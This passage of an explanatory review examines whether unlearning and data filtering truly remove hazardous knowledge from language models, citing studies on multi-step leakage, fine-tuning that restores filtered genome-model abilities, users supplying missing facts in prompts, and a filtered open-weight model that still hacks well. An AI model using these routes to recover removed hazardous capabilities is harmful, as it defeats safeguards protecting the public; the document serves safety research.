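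| Xavier as Wyatt's father, and the siblings | No |
| Xavier as Wyatt's father, and Camila as Nora's mother | Yes: Wyatt has the same father as Nora, and that father's wife is Camila |

Two more links must be deleted, and half of the obvious choices fail. Wu and colleagues record each link as two facts, one from each person's side, such as "Camila's husband is Xavier" and "Xavier's wife is Camila". Counted this way, forgetting one fact means also deleting five of the model's other eleven facts about this family.

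Their own dataset has 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. Forgetting a single relationship in it can require deleting more than ten facts. The team trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the dataset, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. They measured recall and accuracy. Recall is based on a minimal set of facts whose deletion would make the target impossible to deduce, and is the share of that set that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps.

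No method scored 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. With recall of at least 0.8, the best accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent on a model with 7 billion parameters. That model lost almost a quarter of the other facts, about 160, in order to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage.

The need to block deduction accounts for only a small part of this loss, since an ideal method would have deleted about ten facts. The rest was collateral damage, mostly to facts close to the target. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Even a recall of 0.8 may not stop the model from deducing the target again, because every fact in a minimal set is necessary and leaving one in place can be enough.

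### Breaking the routes at their cheapest points

A more precise choice of what to delete reduces the damage. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use characters from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur Weasley. Their method has three stages:

1. It questions the model about people connected to the target, and reads the model's internal activity for names that its answers leave out.
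2. A second language model checks whether each chain of facts really supports the target.
3. An algorithm finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain. The more confident the model is in a fact, the more it costs to delete.

The experiment covered 100 relationships in each of two models with about 30 billion parameters. The table shows the results for an unlearning method that treats the facts to forget as examples of bad answers and also trains on retain text. A score of 1 for broken routes means that no routes are left, and 0 means that the model is as confident in the routes as before.

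| Model | Facts deleted | Routes broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| | Target and cheapest set | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| | Target and cheapest set | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

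Deleting the minimal set of supporting facts from Qwen achieved most of the forgetting and spared most nearby facts. On Gemma, it left open many routes for rebuilding the removed fact. When the researchers used gradient ascent to delete all supporting facts from Gemma, its scores on nearby facts and reasoning both fell to zero, but it still got a perfect score for broken routes. The measure counts any wrong answer about a supporting fact as a break, so a high score is useful evidence only if the model still works.

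Longer lists of targets were harder. On Qwen, the average score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest their search may have found a smaller share of the routes to the extra targets.

A developer using this method on hazardous knowledge would face the same problem, since scientific inferences are much harder to list than family relationships. How much useful knowledge the model would lose depends on which facts it could use to infer what was removed. If every such inference relies on a few specialized facts, the developer can delete those and lose little, but if even one uses only textbook biology, the developer has to delete some of that biology too.

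### Asking questions that take several steps

The score for broken routes measures whether the premises survive, not whether the model draws the conclusion. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, using questions that combine a forgotten fact with another one. For example, a model that is supposed to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France is asked on which continent he held citizenship. The tests cover six patterns of reasoning, three models and six unlearning methods.

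The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost on four kinds of question. The "task vector" method trains a copy of the model on the facts to forget, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Negative preference optimization treats those facts as bad answers.

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Reasoning back from a false consequence | Elimination of alternatives |
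|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| Negative preference optimization | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |

The task vector method cut the model's accuracy by about 60% on direct questions and simple chains, but by less than half as much on questions that require reasoning backwards. A developer who ran only the first two kinds of test would overestimate how much had been removed. The weak points differed between methods and between models, so the pattern for one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

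These results are weaker evidence of reconstruction than they seem. Unlearning may only have hidden the facts the models had learned, so a model that gives the right continent may have retrieved the country instead of deducing it, or guessed the continent from the name. A large loss is also ambiguous, because unlearning may have damaged the model's reasoning or its knowledge of the second fact.

A cleaner test needs a model that never learned the fact, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. These models did about as well as guessing on hazardous questions when the answer options were hidden. But they had little chance to reason, because the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to prewritten answers and had not trained them to follow instructions. The result shows that small models do not rebuild the facts without extended reasoning, but it leaves open whether a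 strong model could do so given hours to reason.

### Deleting a discovery to see if it returns

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes testing reconstruction directly, though the aim is to find out whether AI models can make scientific discoveries or only recombine what they have read.

1. Choose a known result, such as a theorem of moderate difficulty.
2. List its "forget-closure": every statement of the result, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the chains of reasoning that imply it.
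3. Remove all of this from a model, and check with probes and relearning tests that it is gone.
4. Give the model the basic axioms and tools, and ask it to derive the result.

Software can check a model's answer, using a proof assistant such as Lean for a theorem or hidden test cases for an algorithm. Yang suggests, for example, deleting a well-known method for finding a word in a long text and seeing whether the model reinvents an efficient one.

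Yang outlined this experiment but did not run it. It would be hard to run well with current unlearning methods because they often hide knowledge rather than remove it, so a model could recall the result and appear to have discovered it. Filtering the result out of the training data would avoid this problem, but it would require training a new model for every few results.

Yang's proposal also shows a limit of the deductive closure as a safety standard, which is that it ignores how hard a fact is to derive. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, with all valid rules of inference allowed, a developer could not deeply unlearn a theorem without also deleting some of the axioms it follows from. Yang keeps the axioms and deletes only the steps in between, so whether the theorem returns depends on how far the model can reason. In practice, a fact is out of reach if deriving it takes more skill or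 computation than anyone will apply, and more facts come within reach as models improve. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to consider how well people will be able to make it reason in later years.

### Reasoning and measurement

The 2025 reply that models are too poor at innovation to reconstruct anything is now hard to defend. In October 2026, AI models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, and the hypothesis was that every method for solving it must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic's own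 refutation, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Claude could not have copied the algorithm from its training data, because nobody had published one that fast.

But mathematics is the most favorable case for reconstruction, because the axioms already settle the answer and the only difficulty is finding the argument. Many facts in biology and medicine depend on how the world happens to be, and people learned them by measurement. Let E be all the evidence a model has kept, Y a missing fact and f(E) whatever the model concludes from the evidence. Then

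I(f(E); Y) ≤ I(E; Y)

This rule, the data-processing inequality, means that reasoning can extract information from the evidence but cannot add any. If the evidence would be the same whether contaminated batches were unstable 80% or 10% of the time, even a perfect reasoner could only guess which rate was right. Similarly, the new operator at the plant could not work out from past records whether contamination caused instability or resulted from it, however long they thought.

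Most hazardous facts probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the effect of one contaminant has been removed from a model, but the model retains the fact that eight in ten similar substances make batches unstable. It can still predict the missing effect with about 80% accuracy, which may be enough for a saboteur. A long procedure is harder to reconstruct. If it depends on ten separate details and the model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all ten right is only 11% (0.8¹⁰). Better reasoning can improve the model's predictions only up to the limit set by its evidence, and raising that limit requires new evidence.

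Genome models, which learn from genetic sequences as language models learn from text, give some idea of how much the remaining data reveals about what was filtered out. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model was poor at predicting them. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on some viral genomes of the kind left out restored part of the ability, including for viruses outside the fine-tuning set. BioRiskEval, a set of tests for biological models published the same year, led to a similar finding. Its developers could also extract some relevant information from the filtered model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. The recovery came mostly from new data, but the model had apparently learned something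 relevant from the genomes left in its training data.

A model that can run experiments can recover removed knowledge by testing ideas instead of deducing it. In biology, experiments take a laboratory, materials and time, whereas in computer security a model can often test an idea by running a program and reading the error message. Filtering should therefore give less protection against hacking than against biological weapons, even if it removes the same share of the relevant text.

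### A filtered model that can still hack

The largest public example of such filtering is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot said that it had removed hacking material before making the weights public. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed this data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

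Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid pushing the most capable open models further ahead in hacking, and by its own figures the model stayed behind DeepSeek. The model is still strong at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing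 attacks. The released model was the first open-weight model to do about as well on these ranges as a leading closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the institute's hardest range.

One explanation is that the model used its general skill to rebuild much of what the filter had removed, as the critics of *Deep Ignorance* predicted. Exploiting a flaw requires reading code, predicting what it will do, trying something and correcting mistakes, all of which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

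Another possible explanation is that the filtering came too late. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If K3 had already learned about hacking in pretraining, filtering the later training data could not remove that knowledge. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that late filtering achieves much less than filtering from the start.

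This explanation could hold despite K3's low score, because a model can have knowledge it fails to use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation from another model left K3 weak at exploits. If so, further reinforcement learning could have taught the new model to use knowledge K3 already had.

The filter may also have missed a lot, because much writing about security is ordinary advice on finding and fixing bugs. The test may have been too easy to show the full effect. With nothing filtered out, the model solved 90.5% of the tasks, and many of them were probably easy enough that it could lose some skill and still solve them.

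General skill and late filtering both likely contributed, but the published scores don't show how much each did. To find out, Moonshot would have to filter a model's data from the start of pretraining, give it the same later training, and test it on harder tasks. If it still scored near 81%, that would be strong evidence that a model can rebuild the removed knowledge. So far, the case shows that a developer can cut hacking data late in training with little loss of hacking ability, but not that a model filtered from the start would develop that ability.

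### Knowledge that someone else supplies

A model doesn't need to rebuild a removed fact if the user provides it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is. The model retains the concepts of cats, stripes and size, which it needs to reason about other things, such as zebras. If a user tells it that a certain word means a big, striped cat, it can reason about tigers again. Removing the concept of stripes would prevent this, but would also damage the model's ability to reason about zebras.

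The argument applies even to a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training, so better unlearning cannot solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. But the example makes the task look easy, because a short definition contains everything the model needs. If the missing knowledge consists of measurements, the user has to find them before giving them to the model.

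O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtered models perform when the user supplies the missing information. They gave a language model 1,000 abstracts from hazardous biology papers and had it write one multiple-choice question about each. An expert was meant to know the answer without help, while a non-expert was meant to struggle without the abstract but find the question trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but every defense failed when the team combined the abstract with fine-tuning.

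The abstract made each question trivial, so the test measured reading comprehension more than reasoning. A person who has the abstract could also read it without a model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect that a model with search tools would add little to what an attacker could do alone.

O'Brien has since changed his mind. In the autumn of 2026, he wrote that he had based his view too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to code, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal, so a model can be valuable even to someone who already has the information. He now worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic. He thinks filtering prevents learning but is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the missing text in the prompt. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while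 and then fail as models improve, and he calls for more research on models that resist both kinds of attack.

Making a model unable to reason about hazardous biology, even with the relevant paper in its prompt, conflicts with robustness more directly than filtering does. During an outbreak, a hospital could give a filtered model documents that fill gaps in its knowledge, but a model with this restriction could not help with them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can let verified doctors use a version without the restriction. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot tell doctors from attackers, so the restriction would stop both.
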